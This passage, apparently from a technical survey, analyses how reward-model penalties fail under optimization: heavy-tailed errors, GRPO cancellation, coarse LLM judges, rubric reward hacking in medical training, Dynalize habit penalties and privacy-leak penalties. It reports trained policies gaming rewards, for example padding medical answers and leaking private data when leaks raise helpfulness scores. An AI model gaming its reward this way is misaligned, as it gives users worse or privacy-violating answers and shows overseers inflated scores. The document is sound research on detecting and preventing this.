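Suppose that nine out of ten leaky answers to a prompt gain 0.2 points for helpfulness, and the tenth gains 0.8. After a penalty of 0.5, a leak lowers the score by 0.24 points on average. If every leak lost exactly 0.24, the leak rate would fall from 5% to 0.5% at β = 0.1 and to 0.04% at β = 0.05. But the one leak in ten that comes out 0.3 points ahead dominates the average of the exponentials, so the leak rate rises to 10% at β = 0.1 and 68% at β = 0.05, even though the average penalty and gain are the same.

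### Picking the best of many answers

In best-of-n, which has no β, the number of candidates determines how strongly selection favors high reward. The effect on leaks depends on how often the reward model gives very high scores.

Assume that the rest of an answer's quality varies in the same way whether or not it leaks, and that a leak costs d points on balance. To reach a score of t, a leaky answer needs quality of at least t + d, while a clean one needs only t. If $\bar F(t)$ is the share of answers whose quality exceeds t, the odds of a leak among answers that score above t are

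$$\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{leak})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{clean})}\cdot\frac{\bar F(t+d)}{\bar F(t)}$$

More candidates push the winning score up, so the effect of further selection depends on the ratio at high t. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the ratio falls roughly like $e^{-td/\sigma^2}$, and leaks keep getting rarer. For an exponential tail, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t/s}$, the ratio is always $e^{-d/s}$. The penalty multiplies the odds of a leak by this constant, and further selection doesn't lower them. For a power-law tail, such as $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, the ratio is $(t/(t+d))^3$, which approaches 1. The leak rate then returns to its starting value, because a half-point penalty makes little difference among answers that are hundreds of points ahead of the rest.

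The next table assumes a starting leak rate of 5%, a net penalty of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the clean answers. Each row sets a score threshold that one clean answer in 10, 100 and so on exceeds, and gives the share of answers above it that leak. The winner of best-of-n with about that many candidates typically scores near the threshold. In the last column, quality is normally distributed, but it varies 1.5 times as much among leaky answers as among clean ones.

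| Clean answers above the threshold | Normal | Exponential | Power law | Normal, leaky answers vary more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 4.9% | 92% |

The last column is the most worrying because leaky answers score lower on average but more often get the very high scores that best-of-n selects. This pattern is plausible for leaks, since many leaked facts are useless and a few are just what the user needs. If the scores of leaky answers vary k times as much as those of clean ones, leaky answers become more common than at the start once the threshold exceeds $d/(k-1)$. With k = 1.5, that threshold is 1 point for a net penalty d of 0.5 and 4 points for a net penalty of 2. Only about one clean answer in 32,000 scores above 4, so the larger penalty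 helps a great deal in practice, although no finite penalty works for every n.

Training with a KL term has the same weakness. For normally distributed quality, the odds of a leak change by the factor

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d}{\beta} + \frac{(k^2-1)\,\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

Lowering β increases the second term faster than the first. In the table's example, leaks become more common than at the start once β falls below 1.25, and the leak rate reaches 19% at β = 0.5.

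### Heavy and light tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves related results for reward models in general. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution, as with a power law.

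Their first result is that a limit on KL divergence doesn't limit the average reward when rewards are heavy-tailed. A policy can raise its average reward a lot by making extremely high rewards slightly more common, while staying close to the reference policy. If a reward exceeds t with probability $t^{-3}$, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 points to the average, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. With normal rewards and a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence can add at most 0.16 points. A penalty of half a point would make no practical difference to answers with rewards in the thousands.

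Kwa and colleagues also model selection by keeping only answers whose reward exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the kept answers returns to its level before selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If instead the ratio $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ tends to zero and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound. This ratio, which is the one from the best-of-n derivation with d = 1, tends to zero for the normal distribution but not for the exponential or the power law.

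The researchers examined two open reward models to find out which case applies. They used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B, and a smaller OpenAssistant model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Both sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed. The evidence for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores unusually highly. A policy that 1% of the time used the highest-scoring sequence they found would gain less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35 from the starting policy. Best-of-n would need about 1.7 million candidates to reach that divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible sequences, so others may score higher.

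Light tails help a fixed penalty only if leaky and clean answers vary by similar amounts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of true value, and show in a footnote how much this can matter. In their example, true value has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers whose true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Neither true value nor error has a heavy tail, and the errors average zero at every level of true value. Yet selecting for ever higher rewards brings the average true value back to zero, because only mediocre answers have errors large enough to earn the highest rewards. The leaky answers in the last column of the table win for the same reason.

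### When every answer in the group has the flaw

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the group-based training described earlier. In the version that Baldo and colleagues use, the update for answer i depends on its advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where G is the size of the group. If every answer leaks, a penalty p lowers each reward by p and lowers the group average by p, so it cancels. More generally, if a share q of the group leaks, the penalty changes the advantage of a leaky answer by $-p(1-q)$ and that of a clean one by $+pq$. It affects the update only when the group contains both kinds.

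If a group has four leaky answers to the parcel prompt, two with the useful address scoring 2.3 and two with a useless one scoring 1.5, the average is 1.9. Training then makes the useful leaks more likely and the useless ones less likely. Tripling the penalty lowers all four scores and their average by a point, so the advantages don't change. Some implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation, but that doesn't help, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

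How often this happens depends on the leak rate and the group size. If each answer to a prompt has an independent 95% chance of leaking, all 16 answers in a group leak 44% of the time. At a leak rate of 99%, this rises to 85%. So a penalty that a developer adds after the policy has learned to leak has no effect in many groups, or in most groups at a 99% leak rate, even if it is large enough to rank any clean answer first. The penalty can still train the policy out of leaking over many updates if the policy occasionally writes a clean answer.

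The average leak rate doesn't show whether the penalty has a direct effect. A policy that always leaks on 5% of prompts and never on the others has the same average as one that leaks in 5% of its answers to every prompt. But under the first policy, no group contains both leaking and clean answers, so the penalty has no direct effect. In the optimum derived above, by contrast, even very rare clean answers count because the formula covers every answer the policy could write.

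### Penalties that don't separate the candidates

A penalty shared by all candidates also doesn't affect which one best-of-n selects. An LLM judge that marks down all answers to privacy-related questions equally might seem sensitive to leaks, but it wouldn't help pick an answer that leaks nothing.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge's scores can track quality much less closely among answers to the same prompt than across all answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. These figures are for overall quality, but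 a penalty for a single flaw also affects selection only through comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

Rounding can also remove a small penalty. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs. If the penalty for a leak is smaller than one step on the scale, the leaky and clean answers will often tie, and a random tie-break then picks the leaky one half the time.

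When Landesberg had the judge compare two answers directly, the share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement that the judge captured rose from 21% to 61%. Both figures looked better because 500 of the 7,000 pairs in this test included a deliberately bad answer. Even so, the judge could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't reflect.

### Penalties that depend on detection

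When a penalty depends on a judge's verdict, as in the method of Baldo and colleagues, leaks that the judge misses cost nothing. If the judge catches a share δ of leaks and wrongly flags a share φ of clean answers, the average difference between the two kinds of answer is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = w\,(\delta - \varphi)$$

where w is the penalty weight. With no false alarms, this is simply the weight times the detection rate. A weight of 0.5 and a detection rate of 60% make an average penalty of 0.3.

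For the average penalty to exceed the gain of 0.8 in the parcel case, the weight must be above 1.33 if the judge detects 60% of leaks, or above 0.89 if it detects 90%. If the judge that detects 60% also flags 10% of clean answers, the weight must be above 1.6. Small errors in detection matter most when the penalty only just exceeds the gain. A weight of 1 is enough at 85% detection, where the leak rate after training with β = 0.05 would be about 2%, but not at 75%, where it would be about 13%.

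This calculation assumes the judge is equally likely to miss any leak, but selection and training can favour the flaws a detector misses.

### Low weight and no weight

A reward model that penalises leaks too little seems better than one that doesn't penalise them at all. How much better depends on which combinations of helpfulness and privacy are possible.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the case with no penalty. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources mean that improving one eventually requires reducing another. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to improve one that the proxy includes, so the state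 wouldn't be final.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person values the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome sets each to 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, maximizing the proxy sets those two to 7.07 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.14. When they simulated the optimization, total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

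If the trade-off between helpfulness and privacy is a straight line, giving privacy a low weight has the same result as leaving it out. In this example, helpfulness h and privacy q each range from 0 to 10, and the score is h + wq, where w is the weight on privacy. The table shows how much privacy remains at the highest-scoring point on a straight frontier, h + q = 10, and on a curved one, h² + q² = 100.

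| Weight on privacy (w) | Privacy on the straight frontier | Privacy on the curved frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the straight frontier, gaining a point of privacy always means losing a point of help, so the optimum is at one end unless the weights are equal. On the curved frontier, the first few points of privacy reduce help very little, so even a low weight on privacy is enough to keep them.

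For leaks, the shape of the frontier depends largely on how much the gain from leaking varies between prompts. If the gain is 0.8 on every prompt, a penalty of 0.5 leads to leaks everywhere and a penalty of 0.9 to none, as on the straight frontier. If the gain is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no clean answer offers the same help, full optimization leads to leaks on half the prompts with a penalty of 0.5 and on a tenth with a penalty of 0.9. The model then leaks where leaking helps most. The average leak rate would look moderate, but some users would have their data disclosed every time.

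A curved frontier guarantees a compromise only if the score adds up the qualities in a suitable way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to proxies that include every attribute but trade them off differently from the person. It proves that for any point on the frontier, however little the person values it, some such proxy is maximized there. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it gives up satisfaction entirely even though the frontier is curved.

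The same failure can occur in the leak example. If the score is h² + 0.9q² instead of a weighted sum, it equals 100 − 0.1q² along the curved frontier, so it is highest with no privacy. The score still rises with privacy when help is fixed, so a test that adds a leak to an answer would show a penalty.

Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Their result is partly reassuring because the proxy increases with every attribute, so its optimum gives up privacy only when it gains something else. A proxy that omitted privacy wouldn't guarantee this.

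### How optimization pressure affects overall quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of how quality changes as optimization pressure increases. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced human annotators with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers for the proxy scores and tracked the gold scores.

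The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With D as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = D\,(a - bD), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = D\,(a - b\log D)$$

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at D = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

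The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 3.6 for 100. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy for the same change in quality, so KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare how strongly the two methods optimize. Adding a KL term to the reinforcement learning runs had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. The odds formula describes the optimum, so a run that stops early doesn't reach the leak rates it gives.

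Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold scores. If proxy and gold scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the true gain is a fixed share of the apparent gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When quality and error have equal variances, half of each point gained in the proxy score is real improvement, and the gold score never falls. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so answers with unusually large errors also tend to be worse. Too small a penalty for a flaw could cause this, since the flaw makes the answer worse while the accompanying gains in other qualities raise the proxy score.

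Over-optimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, and finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length, a known bias, changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but didn't remove over-optimization and may have made it worse.

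Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the achievable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, or roughly ten times as many candidates in best-of-n.

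They tested the data part of the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noiseless labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. They got similar results when they reweighted sampled answers by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the optimum of training with a KL term. They haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or actual policy training.

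Both scaling studies measure overall quality, so the gold score can rise without leaks becoming rarer. Optimization may also start to do harm much sooner for a single flaw than for overall quality. Of 300,000 comparisons, perhaps only a few hundred involve a leak, and if those determine the penalty, optimization that still improves most answers could already be harming privacy.

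## What happened when models were trained on scores with additive penalties

To use the formulas for selection and training, developers need to know the size of the penalty and of the gains that offset it, but they rarely do before a run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to connecting these sizes with the results of training, because the researchers measured how single edits changed a medical rubric's score and then trained models on that score.

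### A medical rubric before and after training

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, for 300 steps. It wrote eight answers to each medical question, and an LLM judge checked them against the question's rubric of roughly 30 criteria. The criteria had positive weights, so an answer that left out critical advice lost only the points the advice would have earned.

Before training, just naming a medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points, 25 times the drop from the deletion.

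As expected from those incentives, the policy's average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The researchers then scored its answers to questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, in two ways. Coverage is the score on a detailed rubric for each question, much like the one used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

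In one test case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

Two other language models compared the answers without seeing any rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The decline is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the physicians' criteria, though it is much clearer in GPT-5.6-luna's comparisons.

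### Changes that left the decline in place

An obvious possible explanation is that long answers score badly simply because they are long, in which case a shorter length limit should help. The researchers tested a shorter limit and several other changes, averaging the results for each over three training runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
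| Summed rubric | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed rubric, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed rubric, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Summed rubric, KL term with β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Summed rubric, KL term with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed how appropriate they were. All of these runs also subtracted up to half of the maximum reward from answers longer than 4,096 tokens. A typical answer of 11,700 characters is probably around 3,000 tokens, so it would have avoided this penalty.

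The KL term restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. At β = 0.04, the policy gained less than two points of coverage, compared with 5.5 without the term. At β = 0.01, it lost most of the 5.5-point gain and recovered almost no appropriateness.

Fine-tuning the same model on example answers from the same collection, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the questions and example answers weren't the cause either.

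The choice of judge affects the size of the decline but not its direction. Scores fell by 28.1 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the main figures, and by 8.2 when graded by Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the judge used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts match physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians' verdicts match one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure). The match is worse on complex answers, at 0.45 against 0.57, so the exact scores of long answers call for some caution.

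The new weights are the most direct test of a larger additive penalty. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. Appropriateness did not change.

This doesn't show that a large penalty for needless tests would fail, because a deduction of 1 is tiny in these rubrics. In one that the paper prints, the 32 weights add up to 233, so the deduction would lower the score by less than half a point out of 100. The tripled weights are a fairer test. By a rough estimate, they raise the value of a critical criterion with a weight of 10 from about 4 points to about 11, which is more than an answer gains by naming an item.

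The tripled weights probably failed because the training judge, Doubao-lite, seldom detected the flaw. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, it passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, and this share rose to about 45% after training. The trained model often still gives the key advice but puts it deep in the answer. A lenient judge counts that advice as present, so tripling its weight triples the credit.

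### Missing criteria or the wrong sum

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues had already reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). According to the summary in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's gains were mainly in completeness and in criteria that check whether something is present. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that don't specify important failures.

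The later study instead blames the sum. In a weighted sum, each criterion adds a fixed share of the reward, however hard it is to meet. If $p_i$ is the probability that an answer meets criterion i, with weight $w_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A reminder to drink water and a correct judgement about an emergency can count for the same share of the score, but the policy can produce the reminder almost every time. An easy way to gain reward is therefore to meet every simple criterion.

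The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the groups cover recognising an emergency, possible causes, the expected tests and clear communication. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's requirements. If criteria are met independently, the value of one more criterion becomes

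$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the total weight of its group and the product runs over the other criteria in that group. Take five equally weighted criteria that together carry 25 points. In a sum, each is worth 5. In a group, the fifth is worth 16.4 points if the policy meets each of the others 90% of the time, but only 1.6 if it meets each half the time.

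ProRubric also rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a clause stating what would make the answer fail, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent. To separate the effect of this rewriting from that of the grouping, the researchers trained other models on the original criteria, grouped but not reworded. They also had a judge read the whole original list and give one overall score. Another version kept the ordinary sum but added one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

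The next table sets the reward's reaction to three edits before training beside the scores after training.

| Reward | Name an item | Add a needless test | Delete the key advice | Appropriateness after training | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +7.3 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, plus the scope criterion | +3.0 | −4.6 | −0.5 | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria in groups | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
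| One overall score | +1.4 | −4.5 | −1.2 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | +1.8 | −2.7 | −1.1 | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric | +2.2 | −5.8 | −2.2 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, plus the scope criterion | −3.9 | −9.4 | −0.2 | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the same criteria with ProRubric recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points of appropriateness. Since the criteria didn't change, part of the loss must come from how the scores were added up. But adding a scope criterion to the plain sum recovered 8.2 points, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The two changes together recovered 17.1 points, so the explanations seem compatible, though neither change alone comes close to restoring the untrained model's 54.1.

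The researchers don't count the scope criterion as part of their method, because it requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. It is still informative about additive penalties, because failing it lowers the reward substantially. Its weight equals the average weight of a ProRubric group, or between a sixth and a third of the total reward.

The criterion's effective penalty is much smaller than its weight because the judge applies it unreliably. The judge marked the criterion as failed for 54% of the untrained model's answers, and for 82% of the same answers after the researchers added rubric terms. Multiplying this 28-percentage-point difference by the criterion's weight gives an average penalty of about 5 to 9 points for the added terms. Deleting the key sentence raised the failure rate by only three percentage points, so the criterion barely penalizes the removal of critical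 advice.

Across the seven rewards in the table, appropriateness after training was higher where naming an item had raised the reward less (a correlation of −0.93). The deduction for deleting the key advice had little correlation with appropriateness (+0.13), and it was smallest for the reward that produced the most appropriate answers. Seven rewards are too few to establish a rule, and the first and last rows account for most of the −0.93 correlation. All the deductions were small, so the experiment did not test the effect of a large one.

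Results were similar with a larger model. Training Qwen3-8B on the summed rubric lowered appropriateness from 62.5 to 29.5, while training with ProRubric lowered it to 45.8. Adding a KL term also worked better with ProRubric than with the sum. At β = 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness, close to the plain sum at its strongest KL setting, and 30.5 on coverage, better than the sum at that setting.

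### Science, dialogue and writing

The science rubrics differ in having only seven or eight criteria per question, some with negative weights. Training on the summed science rubric still lowered the score on four general criteria for appropriateness by 11.2 points, compared with 28.9 in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue. Training on the summed writing rubric raised the score by 16.0 points, and the researchers don't know why.

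In science, 195 of 300 edits that only named an item left the reward unchanged. A typical criterion there requires a derivation, which a mention can't satisfy. But adding substantive, unrequested material raised the reward by 10.8 points. The negative weights didn't prevent this, perhaps because they apply to specific errors and not to excess material.

The science answers may not have got worse overall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in almost every blind comparison where it picked a winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90%. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges apparently weigh those qualities differently. Grouping the original criteria also helped much less in science, recovering at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

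### Penalties written during training

A developer can watch for flaws that emerge during training but aren't in the rubric, and add a penalty when one appears. Baldo and colleagues automated this in a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers along with their reward model scores. It looks for bad habits that the higher-scoring answers share and describes at most one new habit for an LLM judge to penalise in later answers. The penalty is a fixed 0.5 points for each unwanted habit.

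They tested this on clinical counselling and short stories, training a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps. An outside benchmark measured quality on each task, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, with penalties | Stories, reward model only | Stories, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
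| Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark score at step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, so its grades could have favoured its own preferences, but two other judges found differences of about the same size or larger.

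By the end of training, the average counselling reply showed more than four of the listed habits when the policy was trained without penalties, and fewer than two when it was trained with them. Each habit was penalised 0.5 points, so the policy trained with penalties avoided more than a point of deductions per reply, yet its reward model score was only 0.08 points lower. Most of the habits therefore seem to have added little to the score that a reply couldn't gain in other ways. A counsellor can ask one question instead of three and still be helpful, so even a moderate penalty can remove the habit of asking several.

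Some habits were more persistent than others. Three common ones lasted at low rates until the end:

- telling clients that they had reached an insight before they said so
- asking several questions at once
- opening with filler such as "Okay"

Five less common habits disappeared within a few training steps of being penalized. They included overusing dashes and assuring clients that an exercise wouldn't be a burden.

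The opening "Okay" shows how specific a penalty has to be. When the model was trained on the reward model alone, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until the list of penalties included one that explicitly covered such openings. The earlier penalties for wordy replies hadn't stopped the rise.

In the story task without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, the text it writes before the answer, although the reward model scores only the answer. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

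Dynalize is less suited to a rare flaw like a leak. Each round covers two answers to each of 16 prompts, and the language model can propose a penalty for a habit only if it finds that habit in answers to at least two of the prompts. If leaks occur independently in 1% of answers and the model never overlooks one, there is an 80% chance that it will find enough leaks to propose a penalty in at least one of the 40 rounds of a 200-step run. If leaks occur in 0.1% of answers, the chance is about 2%.

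Dynalize can also remove a penalty too soon, because it does so once the answers from a single training step no longer trigger the penalty. With 512 answers per step, a leak that occurs once in 1,000 answers would be absent from a given step 60% of the time. This hardly matters for a habit like filler phrases, because the penalty can return when the habit does, but a leak may already have done its damage by then.

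Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model itself. They paired replies that showed the listed habits with good replies that didn't, added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original. When they trained a policy on it, the benchmark score rose and then fell, as before.

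The habits under the new reward model were mostly different. One was closing a conversation with a curt "Night." or "Talk soon.", nearly the opposite of the earlier long-windedness. The new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour brevity too much. But asking several questions at once appeared under both reward models, so thousands of examples against a habit didn't always remove the incentive for it.

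The only reported penalty weight is 0.5, for two reward models that may use different scales. The results therefore show that these penalties helped, but not how much smaller they could have been and still helped, or whether larger ones would have removed the persistent habits.

### Penalties for disclosing private information

Privacy experiments come closer to the parcel case. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to share only the information that suits the situation. For example, an assistant booking a medical treatment should pass on the patient's name and preferred treatment, but not the full details of their insurance.

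They used GPT-4 to write about 700 tasks that mix information the assistant needs to share with information it should withhold. A program then searches the assistant's message for keywords from both sets. The reward is

$$R = \alpha\,\frac{\text{required keywords shared}}{\text{all required keywords}} - \gamma\,\frac{\text{restricted keywords shared}}{\text{all restricted keywords}}$$

and a message in the wrong format gets −1. Here γ is the penalty weight and α is the weight on usefulness. With both at 1, sharing everything the task needs and half of what it should withhold gives a reward of 0.5.

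The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with different values of the two weights. They tested each trained model on tasks of the same kind and on PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark in which an assistant acts on a user's behalf. On PrivacyLens, a language model checks the final action for leaks and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| α | γ | All required information shared | No restricted information shared | PrivacyLens leak rate | PrivacyLens helpfulness |
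|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 38.5% | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 76.6% | 78.1% | 35.7% | 2.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 67.2% | 75.0% | 33.7% | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 71.9% | 79.7% | 34.1% | 1.98 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 68.8% | 82.8% | 32.3% | 2.01 |

Quadrupling the penalty weight from 0.25 to 1 lowered the leak rate by only 4.8 percentage points. Quadrupling the penalty again, relative to the reward for usefulness, lowered it by another 1.4 points. Helpfulness changed little and without a clear pattern. The first two columns of results come from a test set of 73 tasks, where one task changes a result by more than a percentage point, so the differences within those columns may be due to chance.

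The design of the reward explains much of this insensitivity. No keyword is both required and restricted, so for any positive weights, the highest-scoring message shares all the required information and none of the restricted information. In the terms of the parcel case, an answer can get the whole gain without the leak, so any penalty is enough in principle.

The weight γ matters even less because Lan and colleagues use the version of group-based training that divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation. If all the messages in a group are in the right format and share the same required information, their rewards differ only through the penalty. Doubling γ then doubles both the differences and the standard deviation, so the update stays the same. The weight affects an update only when the messages also differ in how much required information they share, or when some break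 the format.

The remaining leaks therefore have other causes, and the most likely seems to be that the assistant fails to recognise what is private. The training tasks are short and artificial, while PrivacyLens has long contexts and tool use. Keyword matching can also miss a restricted fact when the assistant rephrases it.

Having some penalty seems to have mattered more than its exact size. Among helpful actions on PrivacyLens, the original model's leak rate was 52.4%. A prompt telling it to reason about what it should share lowered this to 45.7%. After training, it was 39.3% with the smallest penalty weight (γ) and 33.9% with equal weights. The researchers didn't train a model with γ at zero, so some of the improvement may come from practice in picking out the required information.

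*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reduction. It studies research agents, which answer questions by searching a company's private documents and the public web. The agents' web searches can leak the company's private information. Suppose an agent searches twice for a grocery chain's online traffic growth in 2020, and then for something involving the figure 15%. No single search reveals much, but someone who sees all three can guess that the chain's traffic grew by 15%.

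The agents worked through 1,001 chains of questions, most of which draw on both kinds of source. Another language model saw only the web searches and tried to work out private facts. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Training | Chains solved | Chains that leaked | Web searches per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Reward for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
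| Reward for the task, minus a privacy penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for the task without a penalty made leaks 50% more common. With the penalty, the leak rate fell about 80% from its starting level, but the share of chains solved was 1.2 percentage points lower than without the penalty.

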